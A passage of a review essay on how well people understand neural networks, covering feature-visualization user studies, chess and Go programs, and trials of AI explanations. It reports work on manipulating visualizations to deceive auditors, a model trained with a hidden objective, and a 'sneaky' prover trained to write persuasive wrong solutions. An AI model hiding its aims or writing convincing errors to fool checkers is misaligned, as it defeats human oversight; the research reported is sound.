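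Critics of Cammarata's essay made related objections, according to *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. The measurements published in November partly address Potts's objection but not Hilton's, since knowing what each neuron responds to is far from knowing how thousands of them produce an argument.

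Single neurons are already useful for some tasks. In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually not as well as programs trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how networks work. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), it has shifted over the past year towards practical uses like these, which could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people have less to read unless they look at the model's internals.

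## User tests of displays of neural network internals

Researchers often check a display by changing a feature and seeing whether the model's output changes as the display implies. This tests whether the display is accurate, but not whether it helps anyone understand the network. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed simplified tasks for testing explanations on people. In one, forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts what the model will do. Prediction is only one part of comprehension, but researchers can mark it right or wrong.

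### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used this test on single units of Inception v1. A unit here is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. On one side of the screen, the participant sees nine images that activate the unit strongly, and on the other side nine that activate it least. Two new photographs, one from each extreme, appear in the middle. The participant chooses the one that activates the unit more, and would be right 50% of the time by guessing.

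In some trials the 18 reference images were synthetic pictures made by feature visualization, and in others they were ordinary photographs. The researchers included the photographs only as a baseline, but people did better with them. The first experiment had 10 participants and the second had 23:

| Reference images | First experiment, 18 images | Second experiment, 18 images | Second experiment, 1 image |
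|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% | 72% | 65% |
| Photographs | 92% | 91% | 73% |

The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points. Without any reference images, people scored close to 50%, so both displays helped. People also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthetic pictures. People who knew about this type of network did no better than those who didn't. Units that the inventors of the visualization method had picked as especially clear were not significantly easier than units chosen at random.

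The reference photographs arguably had an unfair advantage, because the two test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network responds to real images, which is reasonable. But a participant can also choose the right test image for the wrong reason. If a unit detects feathers, its reference photographs will probably show birds, and a participant who thinks it detects beaks will still choose a bird over a car.

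### Hiding part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a test that participants could fail. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, one with a square patch where it reduced the activation most and the other with a square patch where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activates the unit more. For example, someone who knows that the unit detects feathers should choose the copy that hides a bird's beak over the one that hides its wing.

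The researchers recruited 323 people online and gave each of them one kind of reference image, or none:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67% |
| Photographs, alone or in other combinations | 66–67% |

The margins are between 3 and 5 points. Synthetic pictures gave people no clear advantage over photographs, although they are supposed to isolate what causes a unit to respond. Having any display at all helped only a little. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is easier to see scores 63% without any reference images. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, because the two lead researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better.

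If people knew some answers and guessed the rest, getting half their guesses right, they would have to know 84% of the answers to score 92%, as they did with photographs in the first test. A score of 67% would require knowing only 34%, and they would know 20% without any display. So people could usually tell which images a unit responds to, but much less often which part of an image it responds to. The patches may make their understanding look worse than it was, since a square of fixed size can't cover exactly the part that matters. People tended to do better when the two patches had very different effects.

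### Larger models and weaker responses

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) examined whether larger models are easier to interpret. There was some reason to expect this, since each unit may not have to serve as many purposes in a network with more units. More than 1,900 people took part online in the earlier test with two whole photographs, this time using 84 randomly chosen units from each of nine image-recognition models. The models ranged in size from GoogLeNet, also called Inception v1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

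People scored about 80% on all the models when the reference images were photographs. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the newest designs seemed slightly harder. All nine models are tiny by today's standards and only recognise images, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do with a leading language model. But it is good evidence that a network can become much better at its task without its units becoming any easier to understand.

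For two of the models, the researchers also made the test slightly harder by replacing the most extreme test photographs with milder ones, starting at the 99th percentile, while keeping the same reference images. A photograph at that level still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs, but accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic pictures it fell almost to chance. Seeing a unit's strongest responses apparently taught people little about its weaker ones, which make up nearly all of its activity on ordinary images.

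### Pictures that mislead

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) showed that someone who controls a network can make feature visualization produce almost any picture. The study had no human participants, but its results affect how much people should rely on these displays.

Researchers started with one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier that tells photographs from synthetic images with 99.5% accuracy, and a new unit that copies the feather unit when the classifier detects a photograph and the doughnut unit when it detects a synthetic image. Feature visualization uses only synthetic images, so it draws a doughnut for a unit that detects feathers in normal use.

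Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the network's last layer a false picture in this way, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make units produce the Mona Lisa. With a different trick, they made all 512 units in a layer of another network produce nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy. A company could in principle use such methods to deceive an outside auditor. Using photographs instead wouldn't remove the risk, since Geirhos and colleagues cite later work that manipulated those displays too.

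Feature visualization can also be unreliable in networks nobody has tampered with. If a synthetic picture of a cat shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats. But through the first two-thirds of Inception v1, synthetic pictures of a class produced activations about as unlike those from photographs of that class as photographs of other classes did.

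Part of the problem is mathematical. Suppose two units respond only to an image's brightness, x, which runs from 0 to 1. One has an activation of x¹⁰ and the other x^(1/10). Both are lowest for a black image and highest for a white one, so displays of their extremes would be identical. But at a brightness of 0.5, the first unit's activation is 0.001 and the second's is 0.93. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting activations from the extremes can guarantee better results than always guessing the halfway value. This is a worst-case result, and real units may be more predictable. Still, people can learn almost nothing about how a unit responds to milder images from a display that correctly shows the ones that activate it most.

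### Features of language models

Tests of language models use snippets of text instead of reference images. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested features of a small language model with 135 million parameters. Participants saw five snippets with some words highlighted and had to find the one that didn't activate the feature. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

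The test's designers took it themselves on 56 features and were right 65% of the time on average. They were right 78% of the time on the snippets that activated the features most strongly. They scored over 80% on a third of the features but under 30% on one in seven. This is decent evidence that people can see what many features respond to, though it would be stronger if other people had taken the test. The test doesn't involve labels, so people can do well on a feature even if its meaning is hard to put into words.

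*SAEExplainer* (2026) tested written labels instead, by generating texts to match each label and measuring whether they activated the feature. According to its label, one feature responded to verbs such as "checks" and "signs", but a text written to match the label didn't activate it at all. The feature responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. This test is a good way to catch wrong labels, but it doesn't measure how well people can use correct ones.

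Testing every feature with people would be expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units in GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000. At the same price per unit, testing the 30 million features in the replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku would cost more than $100 million. This is one reason researchers use language models as judges. Paulo and Belrose had Claude 3.5 Sonnet spot the odd text out, and its scores had a correlation of 0.85 with their own. A language model therefore seems to be a fair substitute for a person on this task, but it may not be one on harder tasks.

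### Studies that collect only ratings

Other recent studies asked people what they thought of a display without testing what they could do with it. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents image-recognition networks whose decisions break down exactly into contributions from features, called concepts. For one picture of a school bus, for example, the colour yellow contributes 4.3% of the score for "school bus". The display for each concept shows ten photographs that activate it. A second version also highlights the pixels responsible for the activation (input attribution).

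In the user study, 38 volunteers rated how interpretable these displays were on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated the concepts well above the ordinary units of a similar network. Input attribution raised the ratings of concepts from early layers by about half a point, but the plot of this effect covers only concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without input attribution. Only about four people rated each version, so some of those low averages were probably due to chance, and a second group might have rated even the same display higher. Nobody had to predict which new photographs would activate a concept, so the study can't show whether input attribution improved understanding.

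Sharma and Rawassizadeh (2026) compared their display, *NeuroViz*, with six others. NeuroViz shows a small network while it trains, with green pulses for signals moving forward, red pulses for errors moving back, and weights that change when the errors arrive. Thirty-one graduate students explored each tool for five to seven minutes and then filled in a questionnaire.

| Average rating | NeuroViz | TensorFlow Playground | Other five tools |
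|---|---|---|---|
| Usability (0–100) | 81.0 | 77.8 | 59.8–67.2 |
| Workload (1–5, lower is better) | 1.68 | 1.75 | 2.11–2.38 |
| Trust (1–5) | 4.20 | 3.93 | 3.63–3.94 |

The differences between NeuroViz and TensorFlow Playground, an older tool from Google, could all be due to chance. Nineteen of the 26 students who gave a clear answer said the tools had changed how transparent they thought neural networks were. But all the students had already studied neural networks, and the researchers didn't test whether they had learned anything new. The researchers could have asked, for instance, whether a particular weight would rise or fall after a given error.

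### Predicting what a whole model will do

Someone who can predict single units well may still predict the whole model poorly. Suppose that predicting a model's answer required ten correct judgements about units. Someone who got each one right 92% of the time would get all ten right only about 43% of the time, if the errors were independent. A real answer can depend on thousands of units, although a mistake about one of them may not matter.

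Researchers have also tested explanations of models' final decisions. These explanations usually use methods other than displays of single units. Borowski and colleagues reviewed these experiments in 2020 and found only slightly more studies in which explanations helped than studies with unclear or negative results.

Attribution graphs cover a whole answer, so they would be natural displays to test, but recent evaluations have relied on language models instead of people. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026), a language model grouped the features in each graph, which people usually do by hand. On 100 prompts that need an intermediate step, like the one from Dallas to Texas, it found a group for that step in 97. By automated measures, its groups were as interpretable as those made by people. In *ADAG* (2026), one language model describes the groups and another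 scores the descriptions. These methods could save researchers a lot of time, but neither evaluation shows that reading the graph helps a person predict anything better.

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether the graph helps people understand the model. A fair test would need a comparison group that sees only the prompts and the model's answers, and it would need questions whose answers are hard to guess. Anyone who knows American geography can guess without the graph that the model will answer "Sacramento" to the question about Oakland. It is much harder to guess that Haiku will answer 98 to 36 + 59 when researchers suppress the features for the 6. If people with the graph predicted such answers more often than people without it, that would be good evidence that the graph helps.

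The closest thing to a test on a whole language model may be a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded could both look at the model's features and search its training data, while the team that failed could do neither. The exercise shows that people with enough access can discover something important about how a model behaves, but it doesn't show how much the displays helped.

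## What people have learned from superhuman chess and Go programs

Chess and Go players have had longer than anyone else to learn from superhuman reasoners. IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Most evidence on what players have learned since then comes from records of their games. In one experiment, researchers also tried to teach a program's ideas to leading grandmasters.

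Players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much against them, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. According to TechSpot, the chess program Stockfish is rated about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak rating of Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history. At that difference, Carlsen could expect about two draws and no wins in 100 games. In Go, *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives a rating of 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, and reports that no person has passed 3,900. A person rated 3,900 could expect to beat AlphaGo Zero about once in 1,600 games. These comparisons are rough because programs get their ratings mainly by playing other programs.

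### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search uses these estimates to compare possible continuations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside the network for ideas that people don't have. They treated a concept as a direction in the activations of one layer, and searched for concepts like this:

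1. Take a chess position. Record the layer's activations along the continuation AlphaZero prefers and along several worse ones.
2. Find a direction, using as few neurons as possible, that separates the preferred continuation from the worse ones at every step. Suppose a layer had three neurons, with activations of 4, 1 and 2 in the preferred continuation and 1, 1 and 3 in a worse one. The first neuron alone would separate them.
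3. Find other positions in which the same direction separates good continuations from worse ones. These become examples of the concept.
4. Train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on some of the examples and see whether it plays better in the rest. Filtering for teachability removed 97.6% of the candidates.
5. Keep a direction only if it is easier to reconstruct from the activations in AlphaZero's own games than from those in grandmasters' games. This novelty filter removed 27.1% of the remainder.

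Out of every 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

In one example, the natural move for White is to put a bishop on a good central square. AlphaZero first moves it further, to a square where a Black pawn can chase it away, and then brings it back to the central square. The only difference is that the Black pawn is now one square further forward. That pawn had been protecting Black's king, so a few moves later White can safely give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which are normally worth much less. The sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

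Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the experiment. Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
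|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

The grandmasters' improvement is probably too large to be luck, but it may not show that they learned these particular concepts, because the experiment had no comparison group of grandmasters. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves, although they think this is less likely with players who already search for unusual ideas. They also trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less than it did with the concept examples. The same comparison with grandmasters would show whether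 the choice of examples mattered.

The grandmasters had to use what they had learned in new positions, which is one part of comprehension. At least one of them could also explain an AlphaZero move in ordinary chess terms, saying that it stopped a knight, protected a pawn and prepared for another pawn to advance. But nobody told the players what the puzzles for each concept had in common, and Schut and colleagues aren't sure that their own descriptions capture it. The players may have learned a few useful manoeuvres without grasping the idea that connects them in AlphaZero's network.

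### Professional Go before and after AlphaGo

In its second game against Lee, AlphaGo played the move now known as move 37, which it estimated a human had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Ke Jie, then the world's top player, lost 3–0 to a later version in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his conclusion that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". The version that beat him soon lost 89–11 to AlphaGo Zero.

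*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each one, the superhuman program KataGo chose its own move and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 100 − (55 − 52) = 97.

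They also found the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in their records. The sooner that move came, the more novel they considered the game.

The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also started to leave known sequences sooner. The averages below are in percentage points of winning chance, compared with ordinary moves before AlphaGo, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game:

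| | Before AlphaGo | After AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|
| First new move in a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

New moves were clearly worse than other moves before superhuman Go programs appeared, and almost as good afterwards. But each game has only one first new move, so nearly all of the improvement came from the other moves. Novelty may have helped indirectly, by getting players into positions where they had to think for themselves, but Shin and colleagues leave open whether it caused the improvement.

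Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40% of the players' moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers left these out, the rest still showed a similar improvement.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, yet play also improved between moves 21 and 50.
- Players also got better at replying when an opponent departed from KataGo's choices, which would take them out of a memorised line.
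- Adding 600,000 moves from games between programs to the earlier records hardly changed the trend in novelty. If players had been copying new moves from programs, many of those moves should no longer have counted as new.

These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole openings. They do less to rule out memorised local patterns, because a player can learn a good sequence for one corner and use it in an otherwise new game. Some of the moves that differed from KataGo's may also have come from other programs.

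Two findings in the review *Computers and chess masters* suggest that the programs improved professional play, though something else might have improved it at the same time. In a study by Choi and others, the quality of play began to rise only after a free program became available in early 2017, almost a year after AlphaGo's victory. Go players in the Korean army who had no access to such programs did not improve significantly, while others who had access did. The second finding is particularly useful because the players without access had presumably heard about AlphaGo too.

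Players aren't allowed to consult a program during a game, so they have become better at playing unaided. The Turkish students, by contrast, did worse in exams after practising with a chatbot. A Go player who studies with a program still has to find every move alone in the next game, and has a strong reason to prepare for it. However, players who find better moves can't necessarily explain them better, and none of these studies tested whether they could.

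### Human-computer chess teams

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. Freestyle tournaments later allowed any combination of people and programs, and between 2005 and 2008 mixed teams did better than the best players or the best programs alone. Kasparov concluded from the 2005 tournament that a weak player with a good method for working with a computer could beat a strong computer, or a strong player with a computer and a worse method.

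It is hard to measure how much the people added. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), Kenneth Regan judged the teams' moves with the chess program Rybka, but many teams had used earlier versions of it. Rybka might have favoured moves those versions had suggested, so he began the study again with Stockfish.

A person improves a program's play only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. For example, a player might correct 60% of a program's bad moves but wrongly overrule 5% of its good ones. If the program makes ten bad moves in 100, the player corrects six and spoils four or five, so the team gains slightly. If the program improves until it makes only one bad move in 100, the player corrects 0.6 on average and spoils about five, so the same player now makes the team worse.

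*AI in Chess* (2026), a summary on a personal website, dates the end of human-computer teams' advantage to about 2014. That is only an estimate, since the last tournament in the main freestyle series was in 2008. Programs now have their own championships without human partners, and people work with them mainly to prepare for games. A ChessBase column describes the ideal as reaching a position that a player has studied with a computer and the opponent has not. According to TechSpot, masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, and draws at the top have become more common. So memory may account for more of what players have gained from computers in chess than it seems to in Go.

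The writer Gwern Branwen argued, in a passage that avturchin posted on the forum LessWrong, that people will soon stop being useful in human-machine teams generally. A commenter objected that games with fixed rules and no hidden information tell us little about the rest of human work. Gwern replied that enthusiasts for these teams had been happy to generalise from chess while the teams were winning. Chess shows that a team's advantage can be temporary, but not how long it would last in work where people also have to decide what counts as success.

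### Explaining moves in existing words

A chess program gives its users a preferred move, a score and a list of likely replies, but it doesn't explain why it prefers that move. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked language models to explain the moves chosen by Stockfish 18, which tops a leading list of computer ratings. Each reason had to be a statement that a computer could check on the board.

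The models were given four positions that followed Stockfish's move and four that followed a weaker one. Press and Golubev then tested the models' reasons on 24 new positions: eight good, eight bad, and eight near misses, in which the player started well but later lost the advantage. The score was the lowest accuracy across the three kinds. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the good positions from the bad ones but was also true of a near miss, so it didn't explain why the good ones were good.

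Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1% on average when asked directly. It scored 29.6% when it first collected ideas that were more common in winning positions than in losing ones, and then chose from them. This was the best result of the eight models, but tossing a coin for each position would score about 35% on average. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing explanations than for showing that any of them is good.

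Fifteen titled players preferred the explanations from the new method 60% of the time, which is within the margin of error of 50%. The study didn't test whether either kind of explanation helped them find better moves. Most of the models' collections also included ideas that strong players already know, such as having more pieces or keeping both bishops.

### New words for machine concepts

Familiar chess terms may not fit what the strongest programs have learned. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers.

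*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words for such concepts. If researchers call something in a network "sentiment", people tend to assume that it matches the human idea. A new word reminds them that it may not. It also lets them refer to a complicated idea briefly and combine it with other words, much as a definition shortens a proof. Hewitt and colleagues answer the objection that people could describe any concept in existing words by arguing that the description might be too long to use. For example, someone who had to describe a house every time instead of using the word would find it hard to talk about houseboats.

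They tried this on Gemma, a language model from Google. A model represents each word as a list of numbers. They added a new word and adjusted only its numbers until prompts containing the word produced the kind of answer they wanted. One new word made Gemma write longer answers, and another made its answers more varied. When asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma usually said 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had about a 20% chance of including the right number. The second word raised this chance considerably.

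Those two words convey human ideas to a machine. To try the other direction, the researchers trained a third word on answers that Gemma itself had rated highly. Gemma gave an average of 3.8 out of 5 to answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, and 3.2 to answers that were "extremely not" good. This shows that the word affects Gemma in roughly the intended way, but no person had to learn what it meant.

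A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), asked Gemma to explain its new words. For a word that stood for single-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym. That makes little sense to a person, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The synonym also worked on Gemini, another Google model. People can therefore use a word to control a model while understanding almost nothing about what the word means to the model.

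For seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, the new words produced an average of 92% of the intended change in Gemma's answers. Longer descriptions in ordinary English, which another model wrote from Gemma's explanations, produced 83%. This somewhat supports the objection that existing words are enough, at least for concepts that already have names.

No one has yet tested whether a new word helps people learn an idea they lack. Schut and colleagues avoided the question by teaching with examples alone. One could repeat their experiment with two groups of grandmasters who see the same puzzles, and give only one group a name for each concept. If the names help, that group should solve more new puzzles and be better at saying which puzzles share a concept.

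## Trials of AI systems that explain, check or illustrate for people

A language model, unlike a chess program, can write a reason for almost any answer, draw a diagram of its reasoning, or criticise another model's answer. Carter and Nielsen hoped that AI tools would change how people think, but most trials of AI-written explanations measure only whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual worry is over-reliance, or accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong.

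### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if checking it takes much less work than doing the task. For example, following a marked path through a maze is far quicker than finding one. But checking an explanation of an answer about a passage of text requires reading the passage, which is most of the work of answering.

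In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, they accepted the AI's wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. On harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers when they were given an explanation. They also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation was easier to check, or when a correct answer earned them more money.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the researchers varied the effort required and the rewards separately. But a path through a maze is easier to test than most explanations, because it either reaches the exit or doesn't. Readers who can't test an explanation may judge it by how well it reads, so a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

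### Human-AI teams up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most research on today's kind of language model. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

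The result depended on which was better. When people were better than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own. One set of experiments had examples of both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

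Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, more tasks will resemble the hotel-review task as AI improves.

Explanations did not significantly affect how well the teams did. Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect this if most of the explanations were hard to check. About 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of options, so they are weaker evidence about open-ended work. The estimated benefit of 0.64 may also be too high, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies in which AI helped people were more likely to be published.

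### Training a model to write solutions people can check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to make a model's explanations easier to check. They first trained a model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model got more answers right, but its solutions grew longer, included several methods for each problem and eventually became largely unintelligible.

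They then trained two models against each other:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns rewards for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns them for solutions that are incorrect but still convince the verifier.
3. A new verifier trains on solutions from all the rounds so far, and the cycle repeats.

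The sneaky solutions became subtle. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The sneaky solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. It then rounds up to 4 gallons and charges each flatmate $100, when they need only 3 gallons and owe $75 each.

In a test of whether the training also helped people, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgements of solutions, with a limit of 45 seconds each and no calculator or scratch paper. They judged solutions from the model rewarded only for correct answers more slowly and less accurately than those from the untrained prover. With the helpful prover, their speed and accuracy improved over successive rounds of training, until its solutions were as easy to judge as the untrained prover's. By then it also solved far more problems than the untrained prover.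 This is encouraging because people took no part in the training.

However, the helpful prover solved only about 60% of problems, compared with about 80% for the model rewarded only for correct answers. Researchers call this loss the legibility tax. Training also became unstable when the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out poor training settings as the cause, but suspect that a verifier can be too weak to check the prover's work. That would limit how far the method could help people follow a much stronger model's reasoning.

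Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided most of the legibility tax by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution in a form that is easier to check. The solver got 57.0% of the problems right, and accuracy was 56.9% after translation, compared with 22.3% for their version of the older method. Kim and Lee used small models and didn't test the solutions on people.

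Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends with the same answer as the original, so the translator can replace the solver's reasoning with a different argument. A reader who wants to know whether or why the answer is right may be better off with the new argument, but they won't learn from it how the solver reached the answer.

### Explanations that persuade

Many language models now work through a problem in a long text, called a reasoning trace, before answering. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether traces and other explanations help people who can't check the answer themselves. They showed 125 people with a high-school education eight problems each from India's engineering entrance exam, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged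 as right or wrong.

| What people saw with the problem | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept answers, right or wrong. The table doesn't support this for traces, which didn't change how often people accepted wrong answers. They also recommend giving arguments on both sides, which did reduce how often this happened. But each figure comes from only about 100 judgements, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance.

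People were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time but judged it correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 67% when they found the trace unhelpful. They rated the one-sided argument most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards.

Other recent trials also found that explanations can increase trust more than accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that, compared with people who saw only the AI's predictions, people who also saw explanations followed the predictions more often but made no better decisions on average. They were also worse at telling good predictions from bad ones.

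But explanations helped a lot in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People got 72.5% right when they saw an AI's answers and explanations, compared with 48.5% when they saw only its answers. The AI alone got 60%, so people who saw its explanations did better than it did. Perhaps explanations work better here because an LSAT question contains most of what a reader needs to check them, while the engineering problems required physics and chemistry that the participants hadn't learned. Even so, people corrected fewer than half of the AI's mistakes.

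### Evidence without a verdict

An AI system can also help people check an answer by finding evidence and leaving the judgement to them. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-written answers against documents. Those who saw only relevant passages did about as well as those who saw the whole document, and worked faster. Those who saw an AI's explanation of whether the document supported the answer also worked fast, but they trusted the AI too much and made more mistakes.

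Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared human and AI fact-checking on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, while people judged 75.1% correctly. But people did better on the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident. When people judged those 280 by majority vote and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%.

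The researchers then showed people different parts of the AI's output for the 280 sentences. Web searches and quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. The searches and quotations helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people more when the AI was right, but made them less accurate than they were without help when it was wrong, so it had no clear overall benefit. The team reached 91.3% when people used the searches and quotations.

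This shows that people can still improve on the results of an AI that is more accurate than they are if they work on the cases where it is least confident. The figures are slightly too favorable, because the researchers chose the cut-off for "least confident" after seeing which one worked well. The evidence also stopped helping as people gained practice. By then, showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them nothing.

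### Diagrams of a model's reasoning

A different approach is to keep the reasoning the same and change how it looks. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave 125 students ten solutions each to school maths problems. The students had to say whether each solution was correct and, if not, which step was wrong. Each student used one of four formats:

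| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Steps written like a computer program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph linking quantities and operations | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90% in the first column. The second column is better evidence, since students had to find the error. The differences in time could be due to chance.

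Finding 85% of the faulty steps instead of 66% is a substantial benefit, and it resembles what Larkin and Simon found with pulleys, but the solutions had only four to seven steps, and the students could have solved the problems themselves. All three interactive formats also included a summary of the problem and colour-coded quantities, so it isn't clear how much the graph contributed. The researchers prepared the displays from solutions whose steps they had already labelled, whereas in ordinary use the model that draws the graph may misrepresent the reasoning.

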